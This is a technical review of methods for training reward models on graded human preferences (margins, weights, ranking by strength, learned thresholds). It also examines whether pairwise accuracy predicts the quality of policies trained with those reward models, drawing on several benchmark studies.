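In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used both the ratings of single responses and the graded comparisons in HelpSteer2. This let them compare, on the same prompts and responses, Bradley–Terry training with regression, in which a reward model learns to predict the rating. All their reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training method | RewardBench score | Score when training starts from the regression model |
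|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | Not applicable |
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margins | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry with weights | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the best Bradley–Terry version trained from scratch were only 0.3 points apart. Preference strength added 1.2 points when the researchers used it to weight the loss, but nothing when they used it as a margin. If they had tested only one of these losses, the grades could have seemed either useful or worthless, depending on which one they chose.

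Wang and colleagues point out that the margin loss stays high on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. For a "much better" pair where the better response scores 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. The slopes of the two losses, which determine how strongly the pair affects training, are similar in this case but differ more when the reward model is badly wrong. If the worse response scores 3 points higher, the slope is −1.00 for the margin loss and −2.86 for the weighted loss, so the weighted loss gives an almost three times stronger signal to correct serious mistakes.

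The gain of 1.2 points is about twice the standard error of a single RewardBench score at this level. Part of the gain may also come from selection, because the researchers evaluated several checkpoints for each method and reported the one that scored highest. Cleaning the labels improved the score about as much as using preference strength did. When the researchers kept the pairs whose grades varied widely and averaged all the annotations instead of the three most similar, the score of their best weighted model fell from 93.7 to 92.3.

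The benefit was hard to detect in finished language models. Wang and colleagues trained three policies with DPO, one using only the direction of each preference, one using margins and one using weights. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts judged by GPT-4, the policies scored between 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

### Ranking pairs by strength

Weights and margins require a number for each grade, while *ResponseRank* requires only an order, such as whether an annotator's preference was stronger in one pair than in another. It groups pairs with comparable evidence of preference strength, such as all pairs from one annotator, and ranks the pairs in each group from strongest to weakest preference. It then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to higher-ranked pairs.

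Let d₁ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score in the stronger pair, and d₂ the same difference in the weaker pair. The model assigns this ranking the probability:

P = e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

The first factor is the probability that the stronger pair ranks first, and the second is the probability that the weaker pair ranks above an imaginary pair with a score difference of zero. Because the imaginary pair always ranks last, training pushes every real difference above zero, so the model learns which response in each pair is preferred. For a group with only one pair, the probability is e^d / (e^d + 1), which equals σ(d), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

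Suppose the differences are 2 for the stronger pair and 1 for the weaker one. The ranking's probability is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the reward model swaps the two differences, the loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which preference was stronger.

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, whose four annotators per pair marked each preference as slight or clear. They trained on one randomly chosen annotation per pair, discarded ties, and repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds. They compared four strength signals:

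- agreement among the four annotators, with a slight preference counting half as much as a clear one
- the strength that the chosen annotator stated
- the time the annotator took, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is strong
- random numbers, as a control

RewardBench 2 was the main outside test. Most of its questions offer four responses instead of the two in RewardBench, so random guessing scores about 25%.

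| Strength signal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Agreement | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| Stated strength | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Response time | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Random | 76.3% | 47.7% |

Only agreement gave a clear improvement on RewardBench 2. Stated strength, the signal most like a human grade, gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Stated strength was at a disadvantage, though, because it has only two values. About a third of the pairs had no partner from the same annotator with a different value, so they contributed only the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

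On held-out MultiPref pairs, stated strength reached 73.9%, compared with 70.9% for Bradley–Terry. Random strengths also helped, reaching 72.2%, and Bradley–Terry reached 74.2% when the researchers stopped after two passes over the data instead of three. Most of the apparent benefit of stated strength on this test therefore came from less overfitting.

The method matched the final Bradley–Terry score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs when it used agreement as the signal. However, it needed about 2.8 times as many annotations (0.7 × 4), because computing agreement takes four annotations per pair and Bradley–Terry used one.

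### Soft labels from four annotators

*ResponseRank* also tests another variant, which uses the average opinion of the four annotators as the target probability in the Bradley–Terry loss. This is the closest human counterpart to the simulated soft labels. It scored 0.4 points below plain Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2 (p = 0.694) and 0.3 points above it on MultiPref (p = 0.057).

A second variant took the direction of the preference from the single sampled annotation and used agreement only to set how far the target was above 0.5. It gained 0.5 points on RewardBench 2 (p = 0.314) and 0.2 on MultiPref (p = 0.179). None of the four differences is significant at the 0.05 level.

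These results do not rule out a small effect from soft labels. A difference of −0.4 with a p-value of 0.694 implies a standard error of about 1 point, so the true effect of averaging could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.6. A gain of 5 points, as in the simulation, would be very hard to reconcile with these results, although the simulation used a different benchmark and different training data.

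One possible reason is bias in the targets. If all four annotators slightly prefer the same response, the second variant's target is 0.75 instead of 1. Training settings may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues chose theirs using oracle labels, which favoured soft labels, while *ResponseRank* used the same settings for every method.

### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

The ordered logit model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces the hand-picked probabilities of soft labels with learned thresholds. A seven-point scale from −3 to 3 needs six thresholds, which divide the score difference d into seven intervals. If a grade's interval runs from a to b, the model gives it the probability:

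P(grade) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

The lowest interval has no lower limit, so its second term is 0, and the highest has no upper limit, so its first term is 1. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's grade.

The table shows the probabilities for d = 1, with invented thresholds at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Grade | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
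| 3 (first much better) | Above 3 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| −2 | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| −3 (second much better) | Below −3 | 1.8% |

The score difference lies in the interval for grade 1, but grade 2 is slightly more probable because its interval is wider. The paper treats predicting the grade whose interval contains the score difference as equivalent to predicting the most probable grade, but the two methods give different answers in cases like this.

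Without a further constraint, the scores and thresholds can grow without limit during training. In the example, an annotator's grade of 1 has a loss of 1.41. Multiplying the scores and thresholds by 10 gives a score difference of 10, between thresholds of 5 and 15. The loss falls to 0.01, although the model still predicts the same interval. The researchers prove that once every training pair lies in its correct interval, any such enlargement lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Hard labels cause the same problem in ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

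Their remedy is a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The penalty also limits the scores, because they have to fit between the thresholds. In test runs without it, both the thresholds and the scores kept growing throughout training.

### Results on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

The researchers compared learned thresholds with margins, weights and soft labels. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. The table gives average RewardBench scores, with thresholds symmetric around zero.

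| Training data and base model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

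Learned thresholds came first in three of the six comparisons, weights in two and soft labels in one. With Zephyr on HelpSteer2, soft labels beat learned thresholds by 3.9 points, and with Llama on HelpSteer3 the two nearly tied. But soft labels came last in four comparisons.

The researchers used a single random seed, so chance could account for many of these gaps. In their noise test, the Llama model scored 80.8 on HelpSteer2 when they altered 75% of the training grades by one level, and 84.6 when they altered all of them. More noise should not improve the score, so the 3.8-point difference probably reflects variation between runs.

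That test also provides limited evidence about learned thresholds, because each altered grade moved up or down at random, leaving no consistent bias for the thresholds to cancel. The scores more likely stayed stable because moving a grade by one level never reverses a preference. For example, "slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better".

The second benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers regardless of style. It pairs right and wrong answers in several styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. In the Easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones it has the plainer style. Learned symmetric thresholds had the best total in four of the six groups. But 34 of the 36 reward models scored below 50% on the Hard comparisons, so they usually preferred the wrong answer with the more elaborate style. Recording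 the strength of preferences did not remove this bias, whichever method the researchers used.

Neither table of results includes plain Bradley–Terry training, so the comparison can show which use of the grades worked best, but not how much the grades helped beyond knowing which response was preferred.

### Measuring strength as well as direction

Pairwise accuracy cannot show whether a reward model has learned the difference between "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* therefore includes three measures that compare a predicted grade with the human one:

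- Exact-grade accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two grades are the same.
- Accuracy within one grade is the share for which they differ by at most one level.
- Mean absolute error is the average number of levels between them.

If the human grade is 2 and the prediction is 3, the prediction is wrong on the exact measure, correct on the within-one measure, and has an error of 1. The smallest reversal, such as a prediction of −1 for a human grade of 1, has an error of 2, so a reversed preference never counts as correct on the within-one measure. Mean absolute error penalizes that reversal as much as confusing "slightly better" with "much better".

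The table gives results on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. For the three other methods, the researchers trained the reward model and then fitted thresholds to its scores. The last row is a calculation for a model that predicts a tie for every pair, based on the grade distribution that Wang and colleagues reported for the whole dataset.

| Method | Exact | Within one | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
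| Learned thresholds | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Soft label | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Weight | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Always answering "tie" | About 22% | About 55% | About 1.4 |

Learning the thresholds during training clearly worked better than adding them afterward, but the other methods did worse than a constant answer, so they are a poor baseline. The researchers fitted the later thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models. The margin model was within one grade 77.8% of the time on those pairs but only 48.7% on the test set, which suggests that the thresholds suited the scores of memorized pairs and not those of new ones. Fitting them on separate pairs would be a fairer test. Compared with the constant answer, learned thresholds improved exact accuracy by about 8 points and accuracy within one grade by about 17.

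The paper's main text gives higher figures for the same method, about 55% exact and 85% within one grade. These come from a Llama model on the HelpSteer3 validation set, whereas the 29.7% and 72.5% come from the HelpSteer2 test set, so the two sets of figures cannot be averaged or treated as a range for one test. The researchers used validation accuracy to choose the checkpoint, so the validation figures may be somewhat too high.

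### Error severity and the scale of the rewards

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also measured how wrong a reward model was when it ranked a RewardBench pair incorrectly, by subtracting the better response's score from the worse one's. This error averaged 3.827 for plain Bradley–Terry, with a maximum of about 20, and 0.501 for learned thresholds, with a maximum of about 2.5. The paper presents the 87% reduction in average error as evidence of better calibration.

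However, the two models' scores are on different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps scores small in the model with learned thresholds, and hard labels let the Bradley–Terry scores grow. Multiplying every Bradley–Terry score by 0.131 would give an average error of 0.501 and a maximum of about 2.6, almost the same as with learned thresholds, without changing the ranking of any pair. The reduction in severity could therefore come entirely from scale.

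The Bradley–Terry model is still overconfident by its own standard, because a score difference of 3.8 implies a 98% chance that people prefer the worse response. But the 2022 over-optimization study corrected that kind of problem by multiplying all the scores by one constant. Dividing each model's average error by its average score difference across all pairs would give a comparison that does not depend on scale.

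Counting errors avoids the problem of scale. Plain Bradley–Terry made 433 errors and the version with learned thresholds made 282, which is the paper's only direct evidence that using the grades worked better than using direction alone. These counts are hard to reconcile with the Llama model's scores in the four RewardBench categories, which imply at least 390 errors, so the severity comparison must have used a different checkpoint or a different set of pairs.

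*ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the true and predicted absolute score differences and is unaffected by scale. A value of 1 means that the predicted differences are proportional to the true ones, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about their size. In simulations with sampled choices, ranking by strength raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.68. Computing it requires the true differences, which are unknown for human preferences but can be obtained from a gold reward model.

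### Two readings of a grade

Soft labels and learned thresholds are based on different interpretations of a grade. Liu and colleagues interpret "slightly better" as an estimate of the share of people who would agree, such as 75%, whereas in the ordered logit model it represents a range on one person's scale of preference strength. The table shows what annotators would answer if they followed each interpretation perfectly.

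| Situation | Grade as a share of people | Grade as a range of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers the first response | Everyone answers "much better" | Everyone answers "slightly better" |
| Half strongly prefer the first, half strongly prefer the second | Everyone answers "tie" | Half answer "much better" and half "much worse" |
| Three-quarters mildly prefer the first, the rest mildly prefer the second | Everyone answers "slightly better" | Three-quarters answer "slightly better" and a quarter "slightly worse" |

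In the last row, suppose researchers enter "slightly better" as 0.75 and "slightly worse" as 0.25. The average label is then 0.75 under the first reading, which is the correct share, but 0.625 under the second, so the proxy would underestimate the majority. The ordered logit model has difficulty fitting the middle row because its grades cluster around a single score difference. It can make both extremes common and ties rare only if the thresholds are so close together that hardly anyone ever answers "tie". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by having the reward model predict a whole distribution of ratings for each response.

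HelpSteer2's instructions to annotators fit the second reading better. Wang and colleagues told them to answer "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of taste, and "much better" when, for example, only one response was correct. They also told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. Annotators who followed that rule would all choose the same response but call it only slightly better.

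The MultiPref results also suggest that the two quantities differ. Agreement among annotators measures roughly the share of people who hold a preference, while stated strength comes from one person. Ranking by stated strength gained 0.6 points, compared with 3.0 for ranking by agreement. If stated strength were a good estimate of how many others agree, it should have brought much of the same benefit. The evidence is only suggestive, because a single annotator's slight-or-clear answer is also much noisier than a score from four people.

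An experiment with a gold reward model cannot show whether a graded preference reflects the share of people who prefer a response or how strongly they prefer it. The score difference determines both in the simulated population, so a large share always goes with a strong preference.

### Whether comparisons contain enough information

Even a perfect estimate of the share of people who prefer a response may not show how much the preference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two corrections that almost everyone would prefer, one removing an obvious spelling mistake and the other removing dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model would give both the same reward difference, because people choose the corrected response equally often in both cases.

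No training method can always find the best language model from comparisons that record only which response is better. The proof uses two language models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better response to one of them. Two developers could agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical comparisons, so any method would select the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them.

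Grades could invalidate this argument, because the developers' datasets would differ if one marked the medical correction "much better" and the other marked it "slightly better". Whitfill and Slocum still consider ordinary grading scales insufficient, because such scales do not establish how many slight improvements are worth one large one. They collected more than 25,000 judgments by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, though no one actually paid. Annotators reported that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing a response.

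In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used a gold reward model from Skywork. They trained one policy to match the differences between gold scores and another with ordinary DPO, which used only which response scored higher. The first policy gained 50% more gold reward, and it scored higher after 2,000 training steps than the DPO policy did after 14,000. The test favoured the first policy, because the score differences used to train it were in the same units as the final evaluation. The gold model had also learned its scores from ordinary comparisons, which Whitfill and Slocum themselves argue do not reveal importance.

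In a small experiment, human annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on the direction of preference alone. In a full training run on the collected prices, the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favoured the better response barely changed, from 51.1 to 51.6%. When the researchers weighted each pair by its price, the share rose from 52.8 to 56.7%. On pairs that differed only in style, it fell from 66.7 to 55.6%. The prices had changed which preferences the policy learned, but almost none of this change would have been visible in unweighted accuracy.

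## Whether accuracy against an oracle predicts a useful reward model

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy and cross-entropy of their proxies but did not measure the quality of policies trained with them. The practical value of their 5.2-point gain on RewardBench therefore depends on how well accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts how well a proxy will guide a language model.

Accuracy against an oracle can fail to predict whether a reward model is useful because the policy comes to write responses unlike those in the test set. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how harmful each error is, though ranking the worst response first is far more harmful than confusing two mediocre ones. Nor does it measure the size of the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning uses.

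### Equal accuracy, different choices

Suppose a policy can give six responses to a prompt, A to F, with gold scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One proxy ranks them F, A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them A, F, B, C, E, D. Six responses make 15 pairs, and each proxy gets 10 of them right, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 67%.

The table gives the average gold score of the response each proxy selects from a random subset of the six.

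| Responses to choose from | Proxy that ranks F first | Proxy that ranks A first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 |

With two candidates, the proxies perform nearly equally well. With all six, one picks the best response and the other picks F, the worst. As the number of candidates grows, the gold score of the second proxy's pick rises slightly and then falls, like the over-optimization curves of 2022.

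### Ten reward models take turns as gold

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how closely accuracy and policy quality are related. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same set of about 105,000 pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold–proxy combinations.

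For each combination, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy had delivered:

share of gain = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

Each G is an average gold score. If optimizing against the gold model raises the score from 1 to 5, and optimizing against the proxy raises it from 1 to 4, the share is 0.75.

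| Relation between accuracy and share of gain | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

For the last row, the researchers took the most accurate proxy for each gold model, ranked its policy among all the policies, and averaged the reciprocals of these ranks. Ranking second every time would give a value of 0.5. Accuracy is thus a useful guide, but policies from proxies of similar accuracy often differed widely.

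These correlations were also stronger because the amount of label noise varied widely. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different amounts of the data, the relation was much weaker, possibly because the models were similar in accuracy. Proxies trained on three- and five-level labels are also similar in accuracy.

Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the test pairs set a middling response against a poor one, but for PPO, which pushes the policy further, pairs of a good and a middling response worked better. Calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was a poor predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is discouraging for graded labels, since better calibration is one of their expected benefits. But calibration error also depends on the overall scale of the scores, which has no effect on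 best-of-n.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Under that assumption, the share of the gain that best-of-n keeps has a simple form, where a is the accuracy on random pairs of the policy's own responses:

share of gain = sin(π(a − 0.5))

If a proxy's errors were only random noise, an accuracy of 60% would keep 31% of the gain, 75% would keep 71%, and 90% would keep 95%. The 2022 study had noted that such noise cannot make the gold score fall. In the experiment, the gold score hardly declined under heavy selection when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it declined for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Non-random errors must have caused this decline, and accuracy did not reveal them.

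### Votes on the finished policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes to judge the policies. The researchers chose nine well-known reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random lower-ranked response became the rejected one. The researchers then trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, one on each reward model's labels, and collected 12,190 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models.

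The best policy, trained with the 70-billion-parameter Athene reward model, was rated 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the unmodified Llama model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the unmodified model, though within the margin of error. One of these four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the previous version of the gold model that Liu and colleagues used, and another with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

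RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted them best of all the measures tested, with a reported correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness during training.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The test pairs and the final votes also came from users of the same site, so shared tastes probably account for part of the agreement. Even so, the result supports using accuracy as a measure and suggests that RewardBench's problem was its choice of test pairs.

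### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be of little help in reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, meaning that scores differ little among the responses the current policy is likely to give to a prompt. Training then has little basis for favouring one response over another.

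They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10. The bound applies to the gold score as well as the proxy score, however accurate the proxy is.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, the model that labelled most of Skywork's data, as their gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the gaps between gold scores without changing their order. They normalized all the models' scores to a common scale, so multiplying every score by a constant would have made no difference.

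| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The model with compressed gaps raised the gold score of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training with one proxy worked better than training on the gold score directly. With longer training, using a proxy made the gold score level off sooner and sometimes fall.

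After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the specially built model, which had perfect accuracy and very low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. In best-of-n selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

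The theory implies that graded labels could give a weak signal to a policy whose responses are all about equally good, because they teach the proxy to score such responses nearly equally. Hard labels exaggerate small differences in quality, which might speed up early training but would also reinforce some differences that hardly matter.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder and checks it against the uses of a reward model. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the chance that a reward model has trained on them.

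In RewardBench 2, each prompt outside the ties category has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. If a reward model were right in 90% of comparisons between two responses and its errors were independent, it would get 0.9³, or 73%, of these prompts right. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The gold model of Liu and colleagues got 96.9% on safety but only 37.5% on precise instructions, such as a request to end every sentence with an emoji.

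The ties category has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that each have several equally good answers. Part of the score depends on whether the reward model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

| Reward model | Red | Green | Brown | Correct answers ranked above brown? | Larger gap between correct and incorrect? |
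|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats correct answers alike | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Strongly prefers red | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |

In this invented example, both models would have an ordinary pairwise accuracy of 100%. The category therefore tests something that proxies are meant to learn from tie labels, so it would be well suited to comparing proxies trained with and without those labels.

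The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven standard tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on these tasks was 0.87.

Benchmark accuracy was only a rough guide to how useful a reward model was for PPO. In Malik and colleagues' runs with 17 reward models, the weakest ones gave poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models also failed because they came from a different line of models than the policy. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training a Tulu 3 policy, although both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for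 good reinforcement learning.

### More accurate judges, weaker policies

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported a case in which the more accurate type of proxy usually produced the weaker policy. Their gold judge, trained on readers' votes for Reddit stories, relabelled about 21,800 other pairs of stories. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

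Half of the proxies answered "A" or "B" directly, and the other half wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Training improved them greatly, raising the 4-billion-parameter version's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%.

The researchers then trained policies to write stories using online DPO, in which a proxy labels new pairs of stories as the policy produces them. Each proxy judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared stories from different policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

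The table gives the difference between the highest ratings that policies reached with the two kinds of proxy. A positive number favours direct answers.

| Policy size | Proxy size | Difference in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
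| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct answers did better in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five. The average advantage was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning proxies had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for direct answers.

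This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training objective changed along with the answer format. The direct-answer proxies learned by imitating the correct verdict, while the reasoning proxies learned by reinforcement learning. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints of a single reasoning proxy. Training against the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later one with 82.3%. Both checkpoints had the same format, objective and data, so this is more direct evidence that a more accurate reward model can be less useful, although it concerns only one proxy.

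The main reason for caution is that the gold judge answers directly, as the winning proxies do, and belongs to the same family. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their original models on unfamiliar text. If so, the direct-answer proxies might share the gold judge's preferences without being better judges of writing. The stories give some reason to suspect this, since in one setting 94% of the outputs from the highest-rated direct-answer policy began with the same line.

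They also asked a larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the direct-answer policy's story in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), which is inconclusive. The second judge also belongs to the same model family as the first, and no people judged the stories.

The validation data also overlap, because the gold judge and the proxies were tested on the same 1,000 pairs of stories, and the policies were tested on the prompts from those pairs. The intervals in the table reflect uncertainty in the stored comparisons but not variation between training runs. The finding also covers only creative writing, where no program can check an answer.

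### Does a reward model have to learn how strong preferences are?

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) argues that reward models must learn how much better one response is than another, as well as which is better. It starts from the known optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ. This policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

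If a proxy overrates one response by N and scores another correctly, the odds of the first against the second are too high by a factor of e^(N/λ). With λ = 0.5, an error of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and an error of 2 by 55. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling the error. The paper describes the loss in gold score as growing exponentially too, but only the distortion of the odds does, because the loss cannot exceed the range of the gold scores.

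Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training can leave such errors uncorrected. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. A proxy could add 1 to the score of every helpful answer and subtract 1 from the score of every refusal without changing the differences within the observed pairs, so the training loss would stay the same. But with λ = 0.5, this would multiply the odds of a helpful answer over a refusal by 55. The paper concludes that training has to include the magnitude of preferences.

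Graded labels on the same pairs would not solve this problem. A grade also compares only the two responses in a pair, so grading helpful answers against each other does not show how they compare with refusals. Comparing some helpful answers with refusals would help, even with binary labels.

Graded labels would help with a different error, where the proxy compares the right responses but learns score gaps of the wrong size. If all its gaps are twice as large as the gold model's, the policy changes as if λ had been halved. Hard labels that always favour the response with the higher gold score encourage this inflation, but sampled binary labels do not.

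The paper's own experiments suggest that the size of preferences matters less for best-of-n. With a summarization reward, the largest possible gain within the range tested was 0.387. Best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, achieved 0.385. The best run of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, achieved 0.282. But best-of-n needed nearly 10,000 responses per prompt to get that close to the maximum.

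### The case for accuracy

Measuring accuracy takes far less compute than measuring policy quality. Testing a proxy on 1,024 pairs requires 2,048 scores, whereas each reward model in Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiment had to score about 3.5 million responses. Accuracy is also easy to reproduce, because the same model and pairs give the same figure. PPO results are less stable. Without a KL penalty, their rank correlation with accuracy was 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in a later check with the same reward models.

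Many of the reasons that accuracy misleads also disappear when proxies differ only in their labels. Liu and colleagues' proxies had all seen the same prompts and responses, and those that started from the same base model would suit a given policy equally well or badly. If one type of label gives clearly higher accuracy under these conditions, the proxy has probably learned more from it about the gold model's ranking, which is enough to compare label types as sources of information.

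Accuracy against the gold model is not enough to estimate how much a policy would gain from finer labels. Sampled binary labels contradict the gold model mostly on pairs with close gold scores, so a proxy trained on them may make many of its extra errors on such pairs. Choosing the slightly worse of two similar responses does little harm, so accuracy would overstate the benefit of finer labels in that case. The type of label also changes the size of the gaps between the proxy's scores, which could make the difference in reinforcement learning larger or smaller than we would expect from accuracy.

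### Training policies on proxies that differ only in label detail

A direct test would train policies with proxies that differ only in how detailed their labels were. Wen and colleagues used a similar design, in which ten reward models shared a base model and a set of pairs, but they varied how many labels were wrong. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found no clear difference between policies trained with and without preference strength, but it used DPO without a separate proxy and changed the loss function while keeping the labels the same.

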